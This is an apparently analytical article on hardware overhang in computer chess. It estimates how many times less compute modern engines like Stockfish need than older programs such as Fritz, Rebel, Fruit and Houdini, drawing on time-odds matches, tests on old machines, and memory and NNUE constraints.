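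By the same calibration, nine years of hardware progress amounts to a factor of only about 13, so the gap in years no longer supports the claim of two to three orders of magnitude. But the overhang factor can also be estimated directly from search speeds. Stockfish 8 searches 721,000 nodes per second on a 2.2 GHz Athlon 64. Scaled by clock speed, it would search about 390,000 on the 1,200 MHz Athlon that Shredder 9 needed to pass human level. With three minutes per move, Stockfish 8 needs only 460 to 2,100 nodes per second to reach Kasparov's level, so the old program used about 190 to 850 times as much compute. This rough estimate is probably somewhat high, because the older Athlon would have been slower than its clock speed suggests, but it still supports hippke's original range.

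Stockfish 8 was not the newest engine in either post. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at modern speeds. The experiment therefore compares old programs with the state of the art in 2016. hippke doubted that later engines would add much on a machine as slow as a 486 and guessed that the total would stay below three orders of magnitude.

### Why Deep Blue's node count is so much higher

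Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second, roughly 100,000 to 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs to play at the same level.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of the old program. hippke's factor compares Stockfish with the PC programs of about 2005, which were already much more efficient than Deep Blue. In 2002, Fritz drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik while searching about 3.5 million nodes per second, almost 60 times fewer than Deep Blue. The ratio to Deep Blue includes both this earlier progress and the progress that followed.

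Deep Blue also had special chips that searched each position quickly, but the ratio is no smaller when measured in instructions instead of positions. At 40,000 ordinary instructions per position, Deep Blue did the work of a machine with 8 million MIPS, over 100,000 times the speed of the 486. It used much of that computation on moves that Stockfish would barely search.

Node counts are misleading even between engines on the same machine. On one core of a modern Intel processor, Fritz searches about 3.5 million nodes per second and Stockfish 1.0 about 1.8 million, yet Stockfish 1.0 is slightly stronger. Engines with an NNUE, a small neural network that scores positions in place of the classical hand-written formula, do even more computation per node. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* found that, in very large searches, Stockfish with NNUE needed one-sixteenth as many nodes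 as the classical version to reach the same rating. The classical version searched nodes about twice as fast, so NNUE cut the time needed by a factor of about eight.

### Stockfish 17.1 at 100 nodes per second

In October 2025 Roman Zhukov quoted a much lower estimate in the TalkChess forum thread *The future of computer chess*. According to this estimate, Stockfish 17.1, a 2025 version with NNUE, becomes superhuman somewhere around 100 nodes per second. The estimate comes from an experiment by a user called EvilNalu, which appeared that May in Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025).

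EvilNalu wanted to find hardware slow enough to give the best humans an even match. The slowest machine available was a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a small single-board computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 15 years earlier. Stockfish 17.1 ran on it at 2,200 nodes per second. EvilNalu used the version of Fritz that had drawn with Kramnik in place of a human opponent, assuming it had a rating of 2,800, and Stockfish beat it decisively.

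To make the match closer, EvilNalu slowed the Raspberry Pi to 1,600 nodes per second and gave Stockfish 17.1 less time than its opponent. Fritz's old software did not allow unequal times, so EvilNalu replaced it with Stockfish 1.0, which had performed about 50 points better than Fritz in 100 blitz games, putting its rating at 2,850. Stockfish 1.0 had 90 minutes plus 60 seconds per move, while Stockfish 17.1 had a thirtieth of that, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. This simulated Stockfish 17.1 playing a tournament game on a computer that searches about 50 nodes per second.

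Under these conditions Stockfish 17.1 won 22 games, drew 28 and lost 50. That result puts its rating 100 points below Stockfish 1.0's, at about 2,750. With twice the time, equivalent to 100 nodes per second, it won 43, drew 33 and lost 24, for a rating of about 2,900. It usually got good positions, but when short of time it often overlooked tactics only two to four moves deep.

With 100 games, each of these results has a 95% margin of nearly 60 points. The match used to rate Stockfish 1.0 against Fritz had no more games than that, so the combined margin is around 80 points, even if Fritz's rating of 2,800 is correct. Larry Kaufman raised another problem in the thread where Petersen (2025, *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?*) described a similar test. Citing studies of how accurately people play, Kaufman argued that a player rated 2,700 today is about as strong as one rated 2,800 twenty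 years ago. If so, Stockfish 17.1 at 100 nodes per second would rate about 2,800 by today's standards, roughly level with the best living players instead of ahead of them. However, people would probably miss some of its blunders that Stockfish 1.0 punished.

The result can be compared loosely with Stockfish 8's. In a 40-move game, Stockfish 17.1 had about 10,000 nodes per move in the slower match and 21,000 in the faster one, so it would reach a rating of 2,850 with about 16,000 nodes per move. Stockfish 8 needs 83,000 to 374,000 to reach the same rating. EvilNalu found that version 17.1 searches only 35% as many nodes per second as Stockfish 6. If Stockfish 8 is about as fast as Stockfish 6, version 17.1 needs between an eighth and a half of the time Stockfish 8 does. This suggests that after 2016 programmers kept finding improvements that work on very slow machines, though the two ratings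 have different anchors and the comparison could easily be off by a factor of two.

EvilNalu also estimated that a 386 would run Stockfish 17.1 at 350 nodes per second and play at a rating above 3,000, and that a 286, the generation before, might reach 100 nodes per second. These figures are extrapolations. The 350 is 35% of the 1,000 nodes per second that Stockfish 6 reached on a 386, but the 35% comes from modern processors, which have special instructions for doing many of the neural network's small calculations at once. A 386 has no such instructions, so it would probably run slower than the estimate. EvilNalu added that a 286 would not have nearly enough memory for the network.

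### Tests on old and slow machines

Several people have run Stockfish on slow machines, which goes further than shortening its thinking time on a modern PC.

| Experimenter and engine | Where the engine ran | Nodes per second | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| hippke, Stockfish 8 | Modern PC with reduced search | Simulated | Played itself and older engines |
| EvilNalu, Stockfish 17.1 | Slowed Raspberry Pi with reduced time | Equivalent to 50 and 100 | Played Stockfish 1.0 |
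| Petersen, Stockfish 12 and 13 | Software imitation of an old Macintosh | 300 to 500 | Played dedicated chess computers |
| bnemias, Stockfish 6 | 150 MHz embedded processor | 5,000 | Played M-Chess |
| hammerklavier, Stockfish 6 | Real 386, 486 and Pentium computers | About 500 to 7,500 | Ran speed tests |

Only hammerklavier used real home computers of the period, and those tests measured speed, not playing strength. Getting that far took more than two years of attempts. Another user explained that after Stockfish 6, Stockfish's developers adopted a newer version of C++ that the old compilers could not handle.

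The speeds are approximate. hammerklavier at first reported about 1,000 nodes per second for a 33 MHz 486, starting from 500, but *My Friends! here the compiled files tested! (Include Original Source Code)* gives about 2,000 for the same type of chip. The 75 MHz Pentium was at least three times as fast as the 133 MHz AMD 5x86, partly because hammerklavier had compiled a version specifically for the Pentium. A version compiled better for the 486 might well have run faster too.

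In 2016, in Lejeune's thread *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, bnemias described running Stockfish 6 on a 150 MHz MIPS processor, which bnemias considered equivalent to a 50 MHz 486 for chess. Stockfish scored 12.5 points in 14 games against M-Chess, one of the best PC programs of 1991. M-Chess ran on much faster hardware and searched 300,000 nodes per second, whereas on a real 486 it had searched about 2,000 and played at a rating of roughly 2,400.

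bnemias guessed from this that Stockfish 6 would rate 2,600 to 2,800 on a 486. That seems cautious. M-Chess was running 150 times as fast as it had on the 486, which is just over seven doublings. Even at 40 points per doubling it would have played at nearly 2,700, and Stockfish beat it easily. Fourteen games are too few for a precise rating, and bnemias was quoting the 2,400 from memory. But the gap to the programs of the time is large on any reading. Another user in the thread gave the rating of Chess Genius 1.0 on a 33 MHz 486 as 2,140.

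Petersen ran Stockfish 12 on an emulated Macintosh Quadra against the Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer rated 2,350. Stockfish scored 41.5 out of 42. In one search that Petersen printed, it took almost three minutes to visit 70,000 nodes, close to the 83,000 that Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish 13 then scored 54 out of 59 against a Mephisto Genius rated 2,233. The rating program gave Stockfish 12 a rating of 2,867 and the newer Stockfish 13 only 2,608. Results this lopsided establish little more than a minimum rating. Kaufman calculated that Stockfish 12 could be rated as high as 3,150 and recommended an opponent rated around 2,700.

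Stockfish may also not be the strongest engine for such slow machines. Kaufman (2020), in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, compared it with Komodo at very short thinking times. Komodo and Stockfish 11 were equally strong at about 15 milliseconds per move on a modern processor, when both searched between 11 and 12 plies, and he reported that Komodo was stronger below about ten plies. The simulations with Stockfish could therefore understate what the slowest old computers could have done.

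## Running an old engine on modern hardware

Slowing down a modern engine shows what old computers could have done with it. The opposite experiment gives an old engine more computing power to find out how much it needs to play as well as a modern one. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running both experiments with the same pair of engines, because the two results will probably differ and the difference is informative.

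### Christiano's two matches

Christiano names three causes of progress in chess engines: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He thinks public information is enough to separate the first two. The third is harder to isolate. Some ideas in a 2020 program would have helped just as much on a 1995 computer, while others help only with a lot of memory, many processor cores or a very deep search.

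His design uses two engines from very different times, each of which should be about the best of its day. An engine's "native" hardware is the typical machine its programmers were writing for. In the first match, the old engine plays on its native hardware, and the experimenter looks for the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on its native hardware, and the experimenter looks for how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

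Each match gives an overhang factor, but at a different playing strength. Christiano's illustrative numbers are 1% of the old hardware for the first match and 10,000 times the new hardware for the second:

| Match | Playing strength | Old engine's compute | New engine's compute | Overhang factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What the old engine reaches on old hardware | 1 × old hardware | 0.01 × old hardware | 100 |
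| Second | What the new engine reaches on new hardware | 10,000 × new hardware | 1 × new hardware | 10,000 |

If the new program simply did the same job with a hundredth of the work at every strength, both matches would give a factor of 100. In this example the second match gives a hundred times more. The extra factor must come from improvements that do nothing for an engine on the old hardware, so it measures adaptation:

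adaptation to hardware = factor in the second match / factor in the first match

The first match measures the horizontal distance between the two strength curves near the bottom of the graph, and the second measures it near the top. Adaptation is how much the curves spread apart between those points. A comparison on any one machine will usually give a factor between those from the two matches, so estimates of software progress depend heavily on the hardware used.

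"Adaptation" in this scheme includes any change that helps more on new machines, even if programmers didn't intend it to. Some adaptation was deliberate. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that Stockfish's lead over other modern engines grows with the number of processor cores, because its developers put a lot of work into letting the cores share one table of searched positions. Ideas like late move reductions also count, because they save most in deep searches, whether or not their inventors had fast computers in mind.

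The first match understates what programmers could have achieved on old hardware, since hardly anyone still tries to write the best possible engine for a very slow computer. Christiano therefore wanted to use whichever modern engine plays best on tiny machines, even if the second match uses a different modern engine. In the second match, the old engine may stop improving with more computing power before it reaches modern strength. Even if it would reach that strength, he warned, finding the point where it does could take too much computing time.

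He suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship as the old engine, and the version of Stockfish that won season 20 of TCEC, an online championship for engines, as the new one. On the old hardware, both should use a single processor and no more memory than the old machine had. He preferred to leave out endgame tables, opening books and learned evaluations if producing them took more computation than the old programmers had available. He also wanted to test a third engine, in case some peculiarity of the first two affected only their games against each other. He was less worried about pondering (thinking during the opponent's turn), because it can change the answer by at most a factor of two. hippke later estimated that pondering is equivalent to about 30% more thinking time.

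In reply, hippke proposed testing a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC. These tests would give the rating gains from software and from hardware, but not the overhang factors. Those require the whole strength curves, which Christiano also asked for, with both the old and the new amount of memory.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish

hippke began with the missing half, the old engine on a new computer. No rating list that hippke could find had tested one. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke and Christiano had both thought of Fritz, but Fritz only supports UCI, the standard protocol for controlling an engine, from its version of 2001 onwards. hippke found no converter for the earlier ones. Stefan Pohl, who had experience of testing engines, suggested Rebel 6 instead. Rebel had won the world championship for computers in 1992, and its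 author, Ed Schröder, had made it work with UCI. The connection ran through an adaptor that took time of its own, so hippke allowed Rebel to overstep its time limit by up to a second.

After Rebel had lost all 1,000 games, hippke looked up the ratings to find out how many games a useful result would take. Rebel 6 had 2,415 points on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 had 3,544, a difference of 1,129. By the Elo formula, Rebel's expected score is

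1 / (1 + 10^(1129/400)) = 1 / (1 + 664.5) ≈ 0.0015 points per game

or 1.5 points in 1,000 games. If Rebel never wins, it should therefore draw about three games in 1,000, or one in 333. The post says one in 2,199, which is wrong by this formula. Draws that rare would mean a gap of about 1,457 points.

Because of the mistake, hippke expected that collecting ten draws would take 15 days on one processor core, with games of about a minute each. At one draw in 333 games, it would take a little over two days. Ten draws would still give only a rough figure, with a standard error of about 55 points.

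The 1,000 losses give a lower bound on the gap but no upper bound. If Rebel's true chance of a draw were 3 in 1,000, it would have a 5% chance of getting no draws in 1,000 games. The gap is therefore at least 1,130 points, with 95% confidence, again assuming that Rebel never wins.

This lower bound happens to equal the gap on the rating list. That is odd, because hippke expected Rebel to play much better on a modern computer, which is hundreds of times as fast as a 1995 Pentium, and this should have narrowed the gap. The short games may explain why it did not. If Rebel's rating of 2,415 comes from games with minutes per move, as is likely for a list from that period, cutting its time to a second or two would have cancelled much of the benefit of the faster machine. The adaptor may also have used some of Rebel's thinking time.

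Christiano's second match gives the old engine more compute until it catches up. More games at equal compute would not have answered his question, because they would only have measured the rating gap. hippke estimated that each doubling of compute adds about 70 points for engines on present-day hardware. At that rate, closing a gap of 1,129 points would take 16 doublings, or roughly 70,000 times the compute. If Stockfish had 30 seconds for a game, Rebel would need more than three weeks. Even that would probably be too little, because the gains from doubling shrink.

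### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

hippke then chose two engines that were closer together. Stockfish 3 dates from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. In the same post, hippke reports that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to draw level, with a range of 30 to 35.

The range of 30 to 35 looks too narrow. The sample command in the post plays 100 rounds, and hippke considers 100 games the minimum for a useful result. With 100 games between equal engines, the 95% margin of error is around 40 or 50 Elo points. hippke also found that Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings of compute, or 63 per doubling. An error of 45 points therefore corresponds to about 0.7 doublings, so the true factor could be anywhere between about 20 and 50. hippke would have needed about 3,000 games to get a range as narrow as 30 to 35.

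The two results also aren't quite consistent. At 63 points per doubling, the five doublings in a factor of 32 would gain 315 points, but the two versions are 379 points apart on the CCRL list and 631 apart in the Stockfish developers' own tests. Later doublings normally gain less than earlier ones, so they are unlikely to make up the difference. Perhaps the gap was smaller under the conditions of hippke's match than in either of these sources, or one of the two measurements is inaccurate.

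All the games were blitz, with 30 seconds per game or less. hippke saw consistent results within that range and assumed they would hold for longer games. But in the Stockfish developers' test of versions 14 and 17, the factor more than doubled between 10-second and 60-second games. This is what Christiano means by adaptation. If Stockfish 3 and 13 behave the same way, the factor at tournament speed is well above 32.

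### Stockfish 8 against the champion of 1995

hippke did eventually compare a modern engine with Fritz, the champion of 1995. Christiano had asked for Stockfish 8, because later versions contain a neural network, and training it takes a great deal of computation before the first game. He wanted to compare only the compute that the engines use while playing.

According to the resulting graphs, Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the compute that Fritz used. On modern hardware, the old program could achieve the same result for far less than a thousandth of what the 1995 winner spent on computation. The first ratio is of compute and the second is of cost. Both are for the playing strength of 1995, so they apply to Christiano's first match.

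The graphs give no usable overhang factor for the second match. More compute hardly brings the old program closer to the strength that engines had reached by 2015, so the factor is either enormous or infinite. How much of the improvement came from software therefore depends on the playing strength used for comparison.

The graphs came without full details of the settings or the number of games, so the factor of 50 is an approximate reading from a curve. It is lower than the factor of 190 to 850 found at Kasparov's level when Stockfish 8 was compared with Shredder 9, a program from about 2005. Stockfish's advantage over Fritz should be larger, because Fritz was ten years older and presumably less efficient. The difference in playing strength probably explains much of the gap, since the champion of 1995 played well below Kasparov's level and the curves are closer together at lower levels. The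 Shredder estimate may also be too high, because it was based on search speeds and rating lists instead of games.

### Fruit 2.1 at a thousand to one

Another way to estimate the overhang factor is to play a match at very large time odds and see who wins. In *Stockfish 2020-04-29 (1 kn/s) vs Fruit 2.1 (2800+)*, Zhukov (2020) played Fruit 2.1, one of the strongest programs of 2005, against a development version of Stockfish from 29 April 2020. Stockfish adopted its neural network a few months later, so both engines used a classical evaluation. Both ran on one core of the same Intel i5 processor. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, while Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move.

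In a 60-move game, Fruit has 10,800 seconds and Stockfish has 10.4, so the actual time odds are 1,038 to 1. Fruit averages three minutes per move, as in a human tournament. Stockfish 11 searched 1.34 million nodes per second on this processor. If the April version was about as fast, it searched about 230,000 nodes per move. A computer that needed three minutes to search that many would run at about 1,300 nodes per second, hence the "1 kn/s" in the title. Stockfish was in effect playing on something like a 386, while Fruit ran at the full speed of a modern core.

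Fruit still lost heavily. When the result came up again in 2025, a forum user called syzygy wrote in *The future of computer chess* that Fruit had been "crushed", though it was not at all a weak engine. The overhang factor between the two programs is therefore more than 1,000 at this strength. The exact factor is unknown because a one-sided result shows only that the odds were too small.

The result also suggests that Fruit gains considerably less from each doubling of thinking time when it already has a lot of time. Odds of 1,000 to 1 are about ten doublings. On the mixed rating list from the time-odds tests, Fruit 2.1 has about 2,700 points and Stockfish 11 about 3,500. If ten doublings could not make up those 800 points, Fruit gained less than 80 points per doubling on average, compared with more than 110 in games of a few seconds per move. The gap between the engines may instead have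 been more than 800 points to begin with, which is plausible for games in which Stockfish had a sixth of a second per move.

Fruit ran on a newer computer than its author had, but the machine was still fairly close to Fruit's native hardware. In *The future of computer chess*, syzygy estimates that single-core speed rose less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. The match therefore resembles Christiano's first match more than his second, except that the old engine dates from 2005 instead of 1995.

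Together, the Fritz and Fruit results give a rough idea of how fast the curves spread apart. The factor is about 50 at the strength of the 1995 champion and over 1,000 at the strength of Fruit with three minutes per move on a modern core, which is at least 20 times as large. Part of the increase comes from using a later Stockfish. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds, and if a doubling is worth 60 points, that accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of three or more is a sign of adaptation. It is probably an underestimate, because Fruit was a better program than the Fritz of 1995 and would have been harder to beat at long odds. But the two comparisons come from different experimenters and use different old engines, so they can't replace a proper run of Christiano's design.

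### Houdini 6 at a hundred to one

The largest recent tests come from Agron Kovaci, who runs engine tournaments on a four-core desktop PC. His April 2026 test, *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from before chess engines used neural networks, 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Stockfish 18, which uses a neural network, had 9 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10.

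A score of 65.5% corresponds to a lead of 111 points, with a 95% margin of about 48. Strong classical engines gain around 50 points from a doubling when they have about half a minute per move, so Houdini would need about two more doublings to draw level. This puts the overhang factor at roughly 450, though with the margin of error it could be from 240 to 900. Uri Blass, another user of the forum, guessed that Houdini would win if it had another hundred times as long. If he is right, the factor is below 10,000, but checking this would take about 42 hours per 60-move game.

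Martin Sedlak, a chess programmer, objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal derivative of Stockfish. Kovaci answered that the controversy was well known and had no bearing on how far engines had advanced since. If Sedlak is right, the match in effect compared an older, classical form of Stockfish with a recent one, much like the match between Stockfish 3 and 13. It would then be weaker evidence of how chess programs in general had developed, but the factor would be just as valid for these two programs.

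In May 2026 Kovaci followed this with a tournament under the same time limits, in which Houdini played 50 games against each of twenty engines with neural networks. Houdini also had 512 MB of memory for its table of positions, while its opponents had 16 MB. This probably mattered little, since hippke puts the effect of table size at only a few points for Stockfish.

The label "5Pct" in many of the opponents' names is consistent with the stated odds of 100 to 1. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, Kovaci describes 9 seconds plus 0.1 seconds as 5% of a standard blitz limit of 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. Houdini's limit of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds is five times that blitz limit, and therefore 100 times the 5% limit. If the label meant 5% of Houdini's time, the odds would be only 20 to 1.

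The game records confirm that Stockfish 17 had less time than 20-to-1 odds would have given it. In one 33-move game that it won, Houdini used about 20 minutes, and the record shows 0 seconds for every Stockfish move. At 20 to 1, Stockfish would have had about a minute for the game, or nearly two seconds per move, and many of its moves would appear as 1 or 2 seconds. Houdini used almost all of its time in that game, so it did use the extra time that the odds gave it.

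Kovaci reported that Houdini scored 50.3% overall in 1,000 games and that Stockfish 17 scored 63% against it. After 600 games, the figures had been 49.9% and 66.7%. Houdini's nearly even score puts the overhang factor very close to 100 for an average opponent in this group. The factor is higher for the strongest opponent and lower for the weakest. Houdini's overall result is accurate to within about 13 Elo points, or a fifth of a doubling in compute.

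### What a short match can establish

Kovaci posted the standings while the tournament was running, so one can see how much they moved.

| Games per opponent | Houdini overall | Stockfish 17 against Houdini | Obsidian 16 against Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| 30 | 49.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| 40 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
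| 50 | 50.3% | 63.0% | 65.0% |

After six games against each opponent, when Stockfish 17 had one win and five draws, Kovaci wrote that Houdini's defences were remarkably hard to break, even for Stockfish. Over all 50 of its games, Stockfish won 17 and lost 4. It was Houdini's most successful opponent after 30 games each, but it scored only 57.5% in its last 20, while Obsidian scored 70% and finished ahead of it. With twenty opponents, the current leader has probably been lucky as well as strong, so its score tends to fall afterwards.

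The next table gives the Elo error margin for a match between two equal engines that draw 60% of their games. The last column converts this margin into an error in the overhang factor, assuming the old engine gains 60 Elo points per doubling.

| Games | 95% margin in Elo | Error in the overhang factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 79 | up to 2.5 times too high or too low |
| 100 | ± 43 | up to 1.6 times |
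| 1,000 | ± 14 | up to 1.2 times |

Fifty games are therefore too few to rank engines of similar strength. The difference between two opponents' results against Houdini has a margin of error of over 80 Elo points, while the whole field, from Obsidian's 65% down to 42%, spans only about 160.

The same number of games can still give a useful estimate of the overhang factor. An error of 60 points is large on a rating list, but it only roughly doubles or halves the overhang factor, and these factors range from 30 to over 1,000. The estimate is best when the match is nearly even and the old engine still gains a fair amount from extra time. If the engine gains only 25 points per doubling of time, the true factor could be more than three times higher or lower than the estimate from 100 games.

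A short match can also show that a factor exceeds some value. Stockfish 18 scored 65.5% in 100 games at 100 to 1, almost five standard errors above an even score, so its win is very unlikely to be due to chance. Houdini also had extra memory, which strengthens the conclusion.

Playing more games does not reduce other errors. Kovaci's games started from the normal position or after a single fixed first move, such as 1.e4 or the rarely played 1.g4. In the first 120 games, which used the most natural starts, 75% were draws, compared with 62% over the whole tournament. Draws pull every score towards 50%, so some of the movement in the standings may be due to the openings rather than chance. Games between the same two engines from the same few openings may also be similar, which would make the true error margins wider than the formula gives.

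None of these large time-odds matches measures adaptation by itself, because each uses only one pair of time limits. Kovaci's 1,000 games show that Houdini needs about 100 times as much time to match an average opponent that has a fraction of a second per move. The ratio may be higher when the opponent has several seconds, as it was with Stockfish 14 and 17. Testing this would require repeating the tournament with ten times as much time for both sides, and a single 60-move game would then take more than four hours.

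## Whether the old machines could have held and produced the modern program

Judging by speed alone, a home computer of the 1990s could have played at Kasparov's level with a modern program. But such a computer had little memory and lacked some of the instructions that modern processors have. Somebody would also have had to write the program using only the computers of the time.

### Memory

A chess engine uses much of its memory for the hash table, which records the positions it has already searched. When the table is full, the engine overwrites old entries and later has to search some positions again. hippke conceded in *Measuring hardware overhang* that keeping the memory constant may be unrealistic for very old machines. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish's default table of 128 MB would have been possible on a computer of the 486 era, though uncommon.

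The Stockfish developers have tested much smaller tables. They played Stockfish 15.1 against itself and recorded how many Elo points it lost with each size:

| Hash table | 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 240 seconds plus 2.4 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 16 MB | 0 | 21 |
| 4 MB | 22 | 52 |
| 1 MB | 48 | 95 |

With four times as much thinking time, the engine needs four times as much memory to keep the loss the same. It loses 22 points with a 4 MB table in the shorter games and 21 points with a 16 MB table in the longer ones.

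A slow computer therefore needs only a small table. At a million nodes per second, Stockfish 15.1 searches about 1.6 million nodes per move in the shorter games. Stockfish 8 needs only 83,000 to 374,000 nodes per move to play at Kasparov's level, so 1 MB should work about as well for it as 4 to 20 MB did for Stockfish 15.1. The loss would be around 20 points at most, well under the gain from one doubling of compute. For engines with a classical evaluation, hippke's generous memory setting hardly affects the result. The program itself also fits, since hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on real 386 and 486 computers.

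### How NNUE works and what it needs from a processor

Neural networks demand more of a machine. Yu Nasu invented NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each input records whether a king and one other piece stand on a particular pair of squares. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the example of an input that is 1 if Black has a king on g8 and a queen on d8, and 0 otherwise. There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of other piece, so each king has 64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960 inputs. At most 30 of them are 1, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

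In the first Stockfish network, each input has 256 weights. For each king, the engine adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 sums. It then passes all 512 sums through a few small layers to get the evaluation.

The updating is efficient because, when a knight moves, the engine subtracts the weights for the knight's old square and adds those for the new one, instead of adding up all 30 sets of weights again. It recalculates the full sum only when a king moves, and then only for that king. When the Stockfish developers switched this shortcut off as a test, the engine slowed from 1.29 million nodes per second to 0.70 million and lost 68 Elo points. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that the updates take so little computation that a standard PC can run an alpha-beta search with a neural network without a graphics card.

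Modern processors do these sums with special instructions called vector instructions. Adding 256 weights one at a time takes 256 steps, but an instruction that adds 16 pairs of numbers at once reduces that to 16. Intel's first vector instructions for PCs, introduced in 1997, handled four numbers of this size at a time. The speed matters enough that Stockfish's developers added 13 builds of version 16.1, several of them for processors with particular instructions.

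Stockfish 17.1 reached 2,200 nodes per second on EvilNalu's Raspberry Pi, whose 1 GHz processor lacks the vector instructions that NNUE uses. Stockfish 6 reached 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium, so it might reach about 83,000 on a similar processor at 1 GHz. Stockfish 17.1 therefore ran at less than 3% of the speed one would expect from Stockfish 6, whereas EvilNalu measured it at 35% of Stockfish 6's speed on modern processors. The two chips are too different for an exact comparison, but NNUE seems to run at least ten times slower on old types of processor than its speed on new ones would suggest.

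On that basis, a 386 would run Stockfish 17.1 at about 30 nodes per second, not the 350 that EvilNalu estimated, and would play below Kasparov's level. A 200 MHz Pentium would still reach about 400 nodes per second, several times what the program needs to play at that level. Memory would then be the obstacle, because the first Stockfish network has 40,960 × 256 weights of two bytes each, or 21 MB. That is most of the memory of a typical home computer in 1997, and later networks are larger.

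Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally runs on a graphics card, uses a much bigger network. hippke estimated that it would reach about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed, and that Stockfish 8 would need only half the compute for the same rating. If hippke got the 3,000 figure by slowing down a modern processor, a real Pentium would probably do worse, because it lacks the vector instructions. hippke also warns that an old machine may be unable to run a large network at all.

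### Very small engines

A useful network can be far smaller than Stockfish's. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (Tan and Medina, 2024) describes a network for Chinese chess of about 0.6 MB. In *The future of computer chess*, the programmer Folkert van Heusden says he could just about fit NNUE into 320 KB of memory.

In 2024 FIDE and Google announced a contest for chess programs that play well without powerful computers. Each program could take up at most 64 KB and use at most 5 MB of memory. In hgm and towforce's forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024), one contributor wrote that only a conventional engine with a hand-written evaluation could win. Roman Zhukov later listed the winner as Minifish, an NNUE engine that compresses to less than 64 KB. In Peshkov and syzygy's thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* (2026), Aleks Peshkov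 wrote that Minifish has only 64 neurons and still beat Stockfish's full classical evaluation.

Many computers of the mid-1990s had 5 MB of memory, so memory alone would not have ruled out a small NNUE. The contest ran on modern processors, though, so the older machines might have been too slow.

Some programmers go much further and write engines of at most 4,096 bytes. TCEC holds a separate competition for these engines. According to Chessdom's *Chess bits*, they play above grandmaster level, and the two best, ice4 and 4ku, also compete in the regular season. ice4 is rated 3,151 on the CCRL list.

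kz04px explains in *4ku* that the 4,096-byte version of that engine is compressed source code, which the computer compiles each time somebody starts it. The compiler, the compiled program and the hash table all take up memory beyond those 4,096 bytes. So although these engines show that a strong chess program contains few essential ideas, they don't show that one could run in 4 KB of memory.

ice4 also offers a rough check on the dates. It is 300 points above Kasparov's 2,850. Clover, an engine of similar strength, gained 64 to 112 points per doubling of time, so ice4 could lose three to five doublings and still play at Kasparov's level. Tournament play allows eight times as long per move as the rating list, which is worth three more. Altogether, the computer could be 50 to 200 times slower than one core of the 2013 processor that CCRL uses as its reference. By hippke's benchmarks, that speed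 lies between a Pentium of 1995 and a Pentium III of 1999. A program with a few kilobytes of source code would therefore have matched Kasparov on a home computer at about the time of the Deep Blue match or soon after.

### Whittington against de Man

Programmers disagree about whether to call such improvements software progress. In an October 2025 discussion, *The future of computer chess*, Christopher Whittington, a pioneer of chess programs for 8-bit computers, argued that faster processors and larger memories had made most of the new ideas possible. Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, called the software progress spectacular and pointed to Fruit's defeat at odds of 1,000 to 1.

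Whittington named NNUE and continuation histories as techniques that need a lot of memory. A continuation history records which moves have worked well after particular earlier moves. He also argued that speed can change how a program works as well as how deep it searches. Stockfish builds knowledge about a position in the first milliseconds of its search and uses it to guide the rest, while an older program had to rely on rules its author had written beforehand. As a fair test, he proposed limiting a pre-NNUE Stockfish to 64 KB of memory for its tables. He still expected it to win, but thought hardware had enabled most of the progress.

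De Man answered that pre-NNUE Stockfish would run perfectly well on the computers of 2005. His own computer had 2 GB of memory then, and he thought 512 MB would be more than enough. Thorsten Czub, another user, wanted the comparison made on an 8-bit machine with 64 KB for the program and 8 KB of working memory. Ed Schröder's Mephisto Nigel Short reached a rating of about 1,950 on that kind of hardware. Czub suggested that an idea too big for such a machine may be hardware progress rather than software progress. De Man replied that the programmers of the 1980s had better hardware than Alan Turing had in 1948, so by the same logic there had been no software progress since 1948.

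Whittington's argument works well for 8-bit machines. A continuation history needs an entry for every ordered pair of moves. If it identifies a move by the piece and its destination, there are 12 × 64 = 768 kinds of move and about 590,000 pairs, which take up more than 1 MB at two bytes each. A table that size cannot fit in 8 KB, but it could fit on a PC of the mid-1990s. For the computers in hippke's experiment, the evidence favours de Man. Uri Blass guessed that today's knowledge would add at least 200 points even on Schröder's machine, but that no programmer would do the work without being paid.

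The two sides disagreed less about how the improvements came about. De Man agreed that hardware had enabled them, citing the internet and the ability to test each change in many fast games.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

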